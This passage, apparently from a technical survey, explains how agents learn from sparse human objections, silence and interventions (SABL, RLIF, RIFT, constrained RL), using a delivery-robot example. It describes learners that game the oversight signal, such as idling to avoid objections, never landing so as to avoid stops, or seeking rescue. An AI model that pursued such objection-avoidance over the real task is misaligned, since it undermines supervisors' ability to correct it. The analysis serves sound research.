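Here n⁺, n⁻ and n⁰ are the numbers of times the action received praise, objection and silence. The weight α reflects the error rate, and β is the evidence from one silence, averaged over the possible habits with more weight on those that better fit the history. The algorithm repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. Silence is evidence against an action if β is negative. If β is positive, α/β is the number of silences that cancel one objection, which is listed in the last column of the table above.

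Objections alone may not be enough for this inference. Suppose every route draws an objection on 4.5% of its runs, and the supervisor misjudges one run in ten. All the routes might be faulty, with the supervisor reporting 5% of the faults she thinks she sees, or all might be acceptable, with her reporting 45% of them. Both explanations predict the same data. The robot can tell them apart only if some routes draw more objections than others, or if it has other information that one route is good or bad.

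### Tests with human trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested their algorithms online by having participants train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Participants quit when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

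In the first study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the right response to all twelve points in 53% of sessions. A learner that averaged numerical scores and ignored silence did so in 17%, and one that scored silence as zero did so in 19%.

SABL's advantage must come from how it handles explicit feedback, because it ran with μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1, and it gives silence no weight when the two rates are equal. It treats each signal as evidence about the right action instead of a quantity to maximize, and it keeps only the last signal in an episode, so people could correct a mistake.

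The second study does bear on silence. It compared I-SABL with SABL at the same fixed rates, using 43 people recruited from dog-training forums, 26 of whom finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two reached the halfway and three-quarter marks at about the same speed, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer a trainer's habits. SABL did much worse than in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the dog trainers, who more often praised correct moves and let mistakes pass, so SABL, which ignores silence, missed much of the information they gave.

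Loftin and colleagues also sorted trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. They list 93 who did both, 125 who mostly praised, 6 who mostly punished and 3 who seldom did either. These figures add up to 227, though the two studies had only 169 participants. The list probably counts some people more than once, since they mention in an earlier version of the paper that 69 people trained two or more dogs.

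That breakdown is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn from objections. When people could choose how to teach, almost nobody taught like the delivery robot's supervisor, and for the largest group silence meant "wrong". A company can stop its supervisors from praising by removing the praise button, but that doesn't make them object diligently.

Few trainers teach mainly by punishment, so the evidence on them comes from simulation. Loftin and colleagues had an agent learn which of 192 possible tasks a simulated trainer was teaching, in a grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle. The trainer punished nine in ten of the moves it classed as mistakes and praised one in ten of the correct moves. The results depended heavily on what the agent assumed about the trainer.

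| What the learner assumed | Steps to identify the task | Explicit signals |
|---|---|---|
| She mostly objects (true) | 51 | 11 |
| Nothing; it inferred her habits | 76 | 15 |
| She praises and objects equally | 191 | 37 |
| She mostly praises | Failed in most runs | – |

When the trainer responded to nearly everything, I-SABL needed 44 steps and 39 signals. Silence can evidently replace most of the explicit feedback if the learner interprets it correctly, but interpreting it the opposite way badly harms learning. This trainer objected so reliably that each silence made the odds that the action was correct about six times higher. With a supervisor who reports 5% of faults, each silence would raise those odds by only 4%, and the robot would need many more runs.

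### Silence as "close enough"

Both algorithms still divide actions into right and wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) points out that people also stay silent when they are confused, or when an action seems neither good nor bad. In its model, praise becomes less likely and objections more likely as the action moves away from the one the person prefers, and silence has the remaining probability.

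Suppose someone prefers level 6 on a ten-level lamp and never gives praise. With plausible settings (a maximum objection rate of 80% and a tolerance of one level), she stays silent 68% of the time at level 7 and 21% at level 9. Her silence therefore suggests that the lamp is near her preferred level, though not necessarily at it.

He and colleagues tried this with 40 students and a real lamp. Their method took an average of 6.0 steps to learn a preferred light level for reading, watching videos or talking. I-SABL took 8.2, and a method that scored silence as zero took 14.7. Their method also beat both in a dog-training game with another 40 trainers. But these comparisons test the whole model, so they don't show how much of the gain came from silence. And in the lamp study, people gave "no feedback" by pressing a button with that label, so they were at least paying attention, which isn't true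 of every silent supervisor.

### What people do when they teach

SABL assumes that the trainer's habits stay fixed. Studies of people training agents in small games and simulations suggest that they don't.

People tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of the rewards they gave were positive. Most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was doing anything right. Some thought that praise would teach it better. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that people stopped giving negative feedback because the robot didn't visibly react to it. If so, people may give more negative feedback to a robot that visibly responds to it.

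Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next. A supervisor might likewise object to what they expect the robot to do next, as Poletti and colleagues assume in their stop model.

People also rate the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. In both of its first two runs, the dog either walked straight through the green, took a safe but slow detour, or took the best path. It then took the detour, and workers rated the first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been walking through the green, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best path.

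MacGlashan and colleagues describe this with the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of the agent's current policy. A canal run is 7 points better than usual for a delivery robot that always takes the street, but 3 points worse for one that always takes the sidewalk. The same supervisor might let the canal run pass in the robot's first week and stop it in the fifth. A robot with a fixed model of her habits would conclude that one of those responses was a mistake.

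The advantage of an action also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so a satisfied trainer gives less feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback tapered off during training, though they concede that boredom would produce the same pattern. In the cake study, feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, as people noticed that it was working. The robot should try to distinguish satisfaction from boredom, because only a satisfied supervisor's silence is evidence in favor of its current behavior.

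Human reaction time adds a smaller complication. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, like the one on which MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH, makes another 6 to 24 decisions in that time. It can't treat a step as having received no feedback until the delay has passed.

### When nobody is watching

A supervisor is also silent when she isn't watching. If she watches one run in ten and reports half of the faults she sees, she reports 5% of faults overall, which is the bottom row of the silence table. If the robot knew when she was watching, it could ignore the other runs and cancel an objection after 4 watched silences, which would take about 40 runs instead of 54. Knowing when she is watching helps only modestly if she watches every route equally often, but far more if the robot happens to take the street only while she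 is at lunch.

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes a robot that chooses actions differently depending on whether someone is watching. When someone is, it often tries actions that the person hasn't yet seen. When nobody is, it prefers actions that have drawn more approval than disapproval. In a simulated task of pushing a cup across a table, this method accumulated 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched 20 of 100 episodes, and 6% more when the teacher always watched.

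The results were less clear in the test with people, which had ten participants and found no statistically significant differences. The test also doesn't show how often supervisors look away, because the experimenters sent people behind a curtain at set times and told the robot when they had gone. The method relies on praise to build its list of approved actions. With only a stop button, the robot would have to approve actions that the supervisor had watched in silence, and it would need a model like SABL to decide how many such silences are enough.

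### Telling people what silence means

Researchers could tell people how their silence will be interpreted instead of guessing at their habits. Cederborg and colleagues tried this with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad. Without such instructions, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Afterwards, both groups judged mirror images of the same games.

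An agent then learned to play with the help of each set of judgements. On one of the two boards, its average score was 413 with the original judgements, 410 with those from people told that silence meant "could be better", and 371 with those from people told that it meant "no mistake". The last score was not far above the 354 it scored with no teacher. So the instruction that best fits a stop button produced the least useful feedback. However, these volunteers could still mark moves as correct, which a stop-button supervisor can't.

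Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as approval worked best, even when the teachers had been told that it meant disapproval. This may not mean that silence naturally signals approval. They explain the result by the quality of the recorded play, which was better than random. An agent that counted every recorded move as good did better than one that counted every move as bad, so approval was a reasonable guess about any of those moves, whatever the teacher did. It is also a reasonable guess for the delivery robot, because 80% of its runs are acceptable before anyone has watched them, but not for an agent that starts out behaving badly.

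### Error signals from the brain

Most of these difficulties arise because a person has to decide to respond. Some researchers try to bypass that decision by detecting the supervisor's objection from brain activity. When people see a mistake, their brain's electrical activity often changes within half a second, in a pattern called an *error-related potential*. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this pattern through electrodes on the scalp.

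*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems in which a detector picks up error signals from a person and an agent learns from them. When the detector finds no error signal, the agent can either treat the moment as one without feedback or assume approval. Several of the systems assume approval, which Poole and Lee compare to the presumption of innocence. In one, a robot arm learned to pick the middle object of five. It received −0.5 or −1 when the detector found an error signal, depending on its severity, and +1 otherwise. Another system gave 0 for an error signal and +1 otherwise.

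This removes the sparsity, since the supervisor in effect comments on every step, but each comment is unreliable. Suppose the detector is right 65% of the time, whether or not the action was a mistake. An error signal then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and its absence divides them by the same amount. It takes three or four detected errors to match one objection from the supervisor with the button. But the absence of a signal is stronger evidence than any silence from a supervisor who reports half of the faults she perceives.

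Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, recorded the brain signals of seven people as they watched a simulated robot steer around obstacles. The robot moved every 1.5 seconds, slowly enough for the observer to judge each move, and collected 1,000 judgments in 25 minutes. From these it learned a rough policy, which then guided its exploration while it learned from a reward for reaching the goal. The method worked for the five people whose error signals the detector classified with 60% to 67% accuracy, but failed for the two at 56% and 57%. By the same arithmetic, nine detected errors at 56% accuracy provide about as much evidence as one press of the button.

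The detector also needed training for each person, on about 600 robot moves that a path-planning program had marked as right or wrong. Akinola and colleagues suggest doing this on an easier task, where such labels are readily available. Even so, someone must know the right answers to the easier task before the detector can pick up the supervisor's objections to the harder one.

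## Learning only to avoid objections

An agent can use objections without estimating what the supervisor wants, by treating each one as a punishment and looking for a policy that leads to as few as possible. Suppose the delivery robot has no task reward, so its score depends only on its supervisor's objections.

### The simplest recipe

Luo and colleagues' scheme, Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF), gives a reward of −1 just before an intervention and 0 everywhere else. The agent runs its current policy while the supervisor watches. When she intervenes, she can steer for a few steps before handing back control. RLIF adds every step, including hers, to a dataset and trains a new policy on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The cycle then repeats. The algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

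The penalty applies to a single step, but it also lowers the values of earlier actions because Q-values include later rewards. With γ = 0.99, an action that always leads to a penalty ten steps later has a value of −0.90. If the policy later learns to avoid the penalty after taking that action, the value rises towards zero.

RLIF needs a supervisor who intervenes more often when the agent acts badly, but she doesn't have to drive well herself. Luo and colleagues simulate her by comparing the value of the agent's action with that of the action she would take. She intervenes with a probability of about 95% if the agent's action is worse by more than a tolerance δ, and about 5% otherwise.

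The table shows RLIF's scores with the least skilled supervisors in three simulated tasks, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger is a method that imitates the supervisor's corrections.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
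| One-legged hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

These supervisors were poor at the task but good at judging when to intervene, because a separate, better value function made that judgement. When Luo and colleagues made the judgement worse in the walking task, the score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34, although the supervisor's skill at the task stayed the same.

RLIF was also tested on a real robot arm with a human operator. After six rounds of practice, about 20 minutes in all, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. After seven rounds of practice at unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

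The penalties can't explain all of this. RLIF still scored 75 at hopping with random interventions, which carry no information about which actions were bad. A likely reason is the data it started with. The hopping agent began with 50 expert trajectories, and the arm with five imperfect ones. In the simulated tasks, every step of this data had a reward of 0, while the agent's own actions sometimes earned −1, so imitating the demonstrations was a safe way to avoid penalties. The agent may have learned much of the task from the demonstrations.

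### The idle robot

Without demonstrations, RLIF does not keep the delivery robot from parking at the depot. If the supervisor stops every run on the street or the lawn, both are worth −1, while the sidewalk, the canal path and standing still tie at 0. If she stops only a quarter of the faulty runs, the robot takes longer to reach the same tie. If she objects only to the street, the lawn also ties at 0.

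RLIF's own theory allows for a parked robot. Luo and colleagues prove that the policy it aims for loses at most this much compared with the best possible policy:

$$\text{loss} \le \min(L_{\text{judge}}, L_{\text{driver}}) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

L_judge is the loss of the policy the supervisor has in mind when she judges the agent, and L_driver is the loss of her own driving. The number ε measures how often the learned policy departs from those two policies, and δ is her tolerance. For a single choice of route, γ is 0. If she knows that the sidewalk is best but tolerates anything up to 4.5 points worse, the formula allows a loss of up to 4.5 points, which is enough to permit standing still, a loss of 4 points.

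### A map of everything the agent could do

Pronovost and colleagues explain geometrically when avoiding objections is enough. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the share of its time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The occupancy measure lets us write a policy's value as a weighted sum. Multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives the average reward. Dividing that by 1 − γ gives J(π).

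The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its occupancy measure is a list of five percentages, which are 5, 15, 50, 20 and 10 under its initial habits. Every policy is a point in the space of such lists. If the robot flips a coin to decide which of two policies to follow, its point lies on the straight line between theirs, so the set of points has no dents. The set is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. It would be a triangle if the robot had three options and a tetrahedron if it had four. Each corner is a policy of always choosing the same option.

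Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the supervisor objects to action a in state s. The average objection rate is also a weighted sum:

$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)$$

A weighted sum changes at a constant rate in any direction across the polytope, so it reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face. Pronovost and colleagues call this region the *minimal-intervention face*. If the supervisor stops the robot on the street and the lawn, the face is a triangle whose corners are the sidewalk, the canal path and standing still. RLIF pushes the robot onto that triangle but doesn't favor any part of it.

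In a longer task, the face can also rule out actions that never draw an objection themselves, such as turning into an alley that leads only to the street.

This picture is exact only if the agent can carry out every possible policy, including random ones. A neural network can't represent them all, so the set of occupancies it can produce may not be convex.

### How much the objections leave open

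What matters is how much the policies on the face differ in hidden reward. Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of a supervisor's objections by the largest such difference:

$$\max_{d,\,d' \in \text{face}}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a)$$

Here r* is the hidden reward. A small spread means the objections are informative. If the spread is 0.1, every policy on the face is within 0.1 of the best one there, so the agent can choose any of them. A supervisor who objects to everything except the best action shrinks the face to a single point, so the spread is zero.

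For the delivery robot, the spread is the value of the best remaining option minus the value of the worst. It is 4 when she stops street and lawn runs, because the sidewalk is worth 4 and standing still is worth 0. If she stops only street runs, the spread rises to 5, because the lawn is then the worst remaining option, at −1.

Rare objections can still be informative. If a supervisor seldom presses the button but eventually does so for every option except the sidewalk, the spread is zero, and the robot can make up for the infrequent presses by doing more runs. A supervisor who presses it every time the robot enters the street may still leave a spread of 5, which the robot can reduce only with information from another source.

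### Why randomness doesn't help

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one in RLIF, add a bonus for acting unpredictably so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The bonus is proportional to the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. As its weight ω shrinks towards zero, the bonus selects a single point on the face, which is the most random policy among those that draw the fewest objections.

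That is the same as giving every remaining option a reward of zero, so that only the entropy bonus affects the choice among them. The delivery robot would no longer damage the lawn, but it would split its runs equally among the sidewalk, the canal path and standing still. Its average hidden reward would be 1.67, slightly less than the 1.75 it earned before anyone objected.

A large bonus can even make the objections more frequent. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{-\varphi/\omega}$. If the supervisor stops a quarter of the faulty runs and ω = 1, the robot takes the street or the lawn 34% of the time, up from 20% at the start. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever ω is too large.

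### Letting the prior policy choose

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the prior policy π₀. At each step the agent's objective is:

$$-\varphi(s,a) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It equals Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]. Splitting the logarithm in two and averaging over the policy's actions turns the objective into:

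$$-\varphi(s,a) + \omega\log\pi_0(a|s) + \omega\,H(\pi(\cdot|s))$$

H is the entropy. The middle term acts as a reward that is higher for actions the prior policy was more likely to take. If π₀ chose every action equally often, this term would be the same for all of them and could not rank them, which is why an entropy bonus amounts to zero reward. With the delivery robot's habits, the term is ω times −0.7 for the sidewalk, −1.6 for the canal path and −2.3 for standing still. The supervisor would rank the three in the same order. (Training for language models often uses the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version.)

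For a single decision, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\varphi(a)/\omega}$. As ω approaches zero, the robot stops choosing options that draw objections and chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before. If street and lawn runs draw objections, it takes the sidewalk 62.5% of the time and the canal path 25%, and stands still 12.5%.

The table shows the result for supervisors with different tolerances. Each supervisor objects to any option that scores below the sidewalk by more than the stated number of points.

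| Tolerance | Options left | Spread | Average with entropy bonus | Average with RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sidewalk | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3.5 | Sidewalk, canal path | 3 | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| 4.5 | Sidewalk, canal path, standing still | 4 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| 7 | Everything but the street | 5 | 1.00 | 2.16 |

RIFT beats the starting average of 1.75 in every row, and its advantage over the entropy bonus disappears when the objections leave only one option.

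This works only because the robot's habits were reasonable. Suppose instead that it had stood still half the time and taken the sidewalk only a tenth of the time, with its other habits unchanged. After the supervisor ruled out the street and the lawn, RIFT would earn 0.75, less than half what the entropy bonus earns. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a policy from the face can be best for every hidden reward, unless the face is a single point.

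They also prove that the best policy under the RIFT objective draws fewer objections than the prior policy, unless the prior already draws as few as possible. This doesn't guarantee a higher hidden reward, but another of their results limits the loss in hidden reward to twice the largest gap between the hidden reward and log π₀ plus the logarithm of the number of actions. For the delivery robot, that limit is about 11 points, although it could lose at most 4 by picking the worst remaining option.

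### Running RIFT

The training loop resembles RLIF's. The agent starts from π₀ and runs until the supervisor stops it or the episode ends. A step that prompts a stop gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The agent then updates its policy by *residual Q-learning*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method treats the prior policy as though it were optimal for some unknown reward, then finds how the policy should change when a penalty for objections is added to that reward. It needs the prior's action probabilities but not the unknown reward. It can also reuse old data, which matters when a person has to supply each stop.

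If the learner assumes that nothing follows when a run is stopped, it counts all the reward the agent would have earned afterwards as lost, which is a much larger loss than the penalty for the objection. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the penalty set to zero, which should have left the prior policy unchanged. Instead, the agent learned to avoid stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore adds the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

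The right weight ω depends on how often the supervisor objects. With ω = 0.1, a delivery robot whose supervisor stops a quarter of its faulty runs would still choose the street or the lawn 2% of the time. If she stops only 5% of them, that share rises to 13%, because the old habits outweigh such rare penalties. Lowering ω fixes this, but the learner then has to detect very small differences in reward, which may take more data. In Pronovost and colleagues' tests, RIFT performed close to its best over a ten- to hundredfold range of ω.

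### RIFT in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF in three standard simulations, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), run (Half Cheetah) or walk (Bipedal Walker). The supervisors were all programs. Most used a policy trained on the true reward and pressed stop when the agent's action was worth less than the best action by more than a threshold B. The prior policies, which varied in quality, were trained to imitate demonstrations.

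Lowering B makes the objections more informative, as a stricter supervisor does for the delivery robot. In Lunar Lander, B was 1, 3 or 5. RLIF did well when the objections were informative but got worse as B rose, while RIFT improved on the prior at all three values. The gap between the two methods was widest when the objections were weakly informative and the prior was good, as expected from the geometry.

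Another Lunar Lander supervisor objected only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every objection but never landed. RIFT learned to land. In Half Cheetah, the RLIF agent bounced up and down and crept forward, while the RIFT agent ran faster. RIFT also outperformed RLIF in Bipedal Walker.

RIFT could find behaviour that was absent from its prior policy. When the supervisor's rule forbade descent speeds that the expert used, RIFT landed more slowly than either the expert or the prior. It sometimes circled back and tried again after a failed attempt.

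Late objections barely affected RIFT. It succeeded 99% of the time both with no delay and when the stop came 32 steps after the fault, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%. A late stop puts the penalty on the wrong step, but RIFT can still rely on the prior for the rest of the task.

Pronovost and colleagues also added two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a stop without a fault, and its rate here is the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal-length run. A miss is a fault that the supervisor lets pass, and its rate is given per step.

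| Error rate | False alarms: RLIF | False alarms: RIFT | Misses: RLIF | Misses: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results varied too much between training runs for its rises and falls to mean much. The trend for RIFT is clearer. A miss only weakens the average penalty, but a false alarm also ends the run and cuts off everything that would have followed. Pronovost and colleagues say that RIFT still has a statistically significant advantage under extreme false alarms. That is true at 95% but not at 99%, where the two methods perform equally.

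The figures for misses are less reassuring than they look for anyone working with few objections. A supervisor who misses 99% of faulty steps still has a 63% chance of catching a fault that lasts 100 steps. Training also took 2.5 million steps, which a person would need about 69 hours to watch at ten steps a second, the speed of Luo and colleagues' robot arm.

In the most informative test, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior they expected to make RIFT useless. They trained it from scratch on only the objections, with an entropy bonus. The prior was fairly capable, completing the task almost half the time, but RIFT barely changed its success rate. The prior contained only what it had learned from the objections, so its log-probabilities added no information about which of the remaining behaviours was better.

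The experiments are only a limited test of using the prior's log-probabilities. The actual values made training unstable, so Pronovost and colleagues replaced them with the log-probabilities of a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action. This penalizes the agent in proportion to the squared distance between its action and the preferred one. The replacement keeps the prior's preferred action but discards most of the information about how the prior ranked the alternatives.

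### Whether people object to an idle robot

The simulated supervisors in most of these tests react to single bad actions. People behaved differently in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026), where eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks, over 24 training runs. The paper compared the moments when participants took over with the moments when they didn't, using value functions trained on the true task reward. The robot's actions were about equally good in both, but takeovers tended to follow a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or lost ground.

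Their alternative model looks back k steps and asks how much the value of the robot's situation has risen:

$$P(\text{intervention}) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \text{threshold}\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

V*(s) is the reward that an expert could expect from state s onwards, and α is the larger of the two probabilities. Teegavarapu and colleagues used simulated supervisors to rank six learning methods and compared the rankings with results from real people. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, and the single-action model did worse. The comparison was small, with six methods and eight participants, and the researchers chose k and the threshold to fit human data.

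If supervisors do behave this way, the robot's idling is partly a product of the simulations. Standing still makes no progress, so supervisors would object to it and it would no longer tie with the other options. The delivery robot would then choose between the sidewalk and the canal path, and even with a plain entropy bonus it would average 2.50 instead of 1.67. This may be another reason RLIF worked on the real arm. The operator stepped in whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly, which presumably included doing nothing.

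The finding may not apply to a supervisor who has only a stop button. The participants could take over and move the task along. But pressing stop on a robot that isn't moving changes nothing, so the supervisor has little reason to do it unless someone has told her that it counts as a complaint.

### Blaming the steps before an objection

If people object to a stretch of poor progress, a penalty on the final step alone is a crude match. RLIF relies on repeated training to carry the blame backwards. *Res-HIL* places it there directly, using the rule of thumb that earlier steps deserve less. If an intervention follows step t, then step t − i gets this reward:

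$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

In the experiments, λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, so the last three steps lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. Success also earns a task reward of 10. Only the first two interventions in an episode incur penalties, so an episode can lose at most about 0.2 this way, which keeps frequent interventions from outweighing the reward for success.

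Even so, these small penalties made a large difference in the easiest of the five tasks, fitting a peg into a hole. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes of training with a human operator. Without the penalties, the method reached 92% and still hadn't settled after 30 minutes.

Three steps cover only 0.43 seconds on this robot, well within the range of human reaction times. If the operator takes half a second to react, every penalised step comes after the fault she noticed. A longer window would include the fault but also penalise more harmless steps. Repeated training makes this trade-off less severe, because it penalises an earlier action only if the agent's current policy still tends to get into trouble afterwards.

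Other methods handle the steps before an intervention differently. According to *Res-HIL*, Sirius, the robot system that treats takeovers as evidence of trust, drops a fixed window of these steps from the data it imitates. PACT learns from demonstrations what progress looks like and uses that to find where a run went wrong. This approach fits the finding about stalled progress better than a fixed window does, but it requires demonstrations.

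### When the supervisor also takes over

If the supervisor finds the robot parked and drives it along the sidewalk, she shows it where to go. RLIF makes little use of this demonstration, because the steps she controls get a reward of 0, the same as parking when nobody objects. Most newer methods also imitate her actions, and the imitation can matter more than the penalty. In the peg task, *Res-HIL* reached only 20% success when the learner stopped imitating the human's actions.

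*Res-HIL* also stays close to a prior policy, but uses a different method from RIFT. It freezes a policy learned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second network to add small corrections, with a penalty on their size. Across five tasks, the frozen policy succeeded 28% to 70% of the time, and the corrected policy succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Unlike the RIFT results, these come from a real robot and human interventions, but the task reward and the imitation of human actions also contributed to the improvement.

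Imitation can also teach bad habits. *ROVE* (2026) studies humanoid robots, which are hard to steer by hand. Even skilled operators hesitate after taking over, pull the robot's hand back or spend time matching its posture. HG-DAgger, which imitates everything the operator does, often hesitated too, and performed worse than its starting policy on both tasks. *ROVE* applies its large penalty at the end of this adjustment period instead of at the moment of takeover, so that the learner doesn't treat the operator's adjustments as part of the recovery.

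*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) varies how closely a robot imitates human operators. The method estimates how consistently operators act in each state, then keeps the robot close to their behaviour where they nearly always do the same thing and lets it learn more from its task reward where their actions vary. On a task that involved hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, the robot reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered its data. On a simpler task, a robot trained with a fixed amount of imitation improved quickly at first, but its performance later fell.

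Rewarding the human's actions can also teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone will rescue it. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus to every step under human control, so that the robot explores what the person showed it. Ordinary training would pass that bonus back to the steps before the takeover. They avoid this by keeping two value estimates. The robot chooses actions using the one that includes the bonus. All estimates of future reward come from the other, which leaves it out, so the bonus never reaches the mistake that prompted the takeover.

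## Learning a hidden constraint when the task reward is known

The task reward gives the delivery robot a reason to deliver parcels and lets it rank the three options that draw no objections. But the reward is higher for the street (6 points) and the lawn (5) than for the sidewalk (4), so the robot still has to learn from objections how much to penalise each route.

### Putting a price on cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP with two additions, a cost C for each state and action and a limit b on the total. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most task reward while keeping its average cost within the limit:

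$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = E\,[\,C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2 C_2+\dots\,]\le b$$

The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit into a price. The agent pays λ, the *multiplier*, for every unit of cost, so it maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$ as in ordinary reinforcement learning. After each round of runs, the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-b)\big)$$

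The price rises while the policy costs more than the limit and falls while it costs less. The number η sets how fast.

Suppose for now that the robot knows the true costs (12 for the street, 6 for the lawn) and the limit is zero. With a penalty weight of 0, it takes the street. If η = 0.01 and the weight changes after every run, each street run raises the weight by 0.12. At 0.12 the street is still worth 4.56, more than the sidewalk. At 0.24 the street is worth 3.12, the lawn 3.56 and the sidewalk 4, so the robot switches to the sidewalk after two street runs and stays there.

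A rising penalty weight also corrects for costs on the wrong scale. The stop model of Poletti and colleagues uses a fixed weight, and under it a robot that put the street's cost at 1.2 instead of 12 took the street. With a rising weight and a cost limit of zero, the weight would grow ten times as large to compensate, and the robot would still end up on the sidewalk.

Standing still scores 0 whatever the penalty weight, so taking the sidewalk scores higher as long as the robot believes the sidewalk is harmless. If the robot wrongly attributes even a small harm to both the sidewalk and the canal path, the penalty weight keeps rising until the robot stands still. A known task reward therefore rules out standing still only if the robot recognizes at least one useful route as harmless.

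A limit above zero allows some harm, because it applies to the average cost. With a limit of 1.2 and the same η, the robot settles into a cycle of nine sidewalk runs followed by one street run. The penalty weight slowly falls during the sidewalk runs until the street becomes worthwhile again. The average cost is exactly 1.2, so the robot meets the limit even if the supervisor wants no street runs at all.

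### Staying within the limit while learning

Even with a limit of zero, the robot took the street twice before the penalty was high enough to keep it off. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that *primal-dual* methods, the family that includes the Lagrangian method, can break the limit many times before arriving at a policy that meets it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a primal-dual method that learns from people who say which of two trajectories is more helpful and which is more harmless.

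Chen and colleagues replace the price with a *log barrier*. In terms of cost, the agent maximizes:

$$J(\pi)+\kappa\,\log\big(b-J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, which pushes the policy away from the limit. If the limit is 1.2 and κ = 0.1, a delivery robot that divides its runs between the street and the sidewalk would take the street on 5% of them, though the limit would allow 10%. The agent estimates its remaining margin from yes-or-no safety judgements, assumes the margin is smaller than the estimate, and takes steps too small to cross it.

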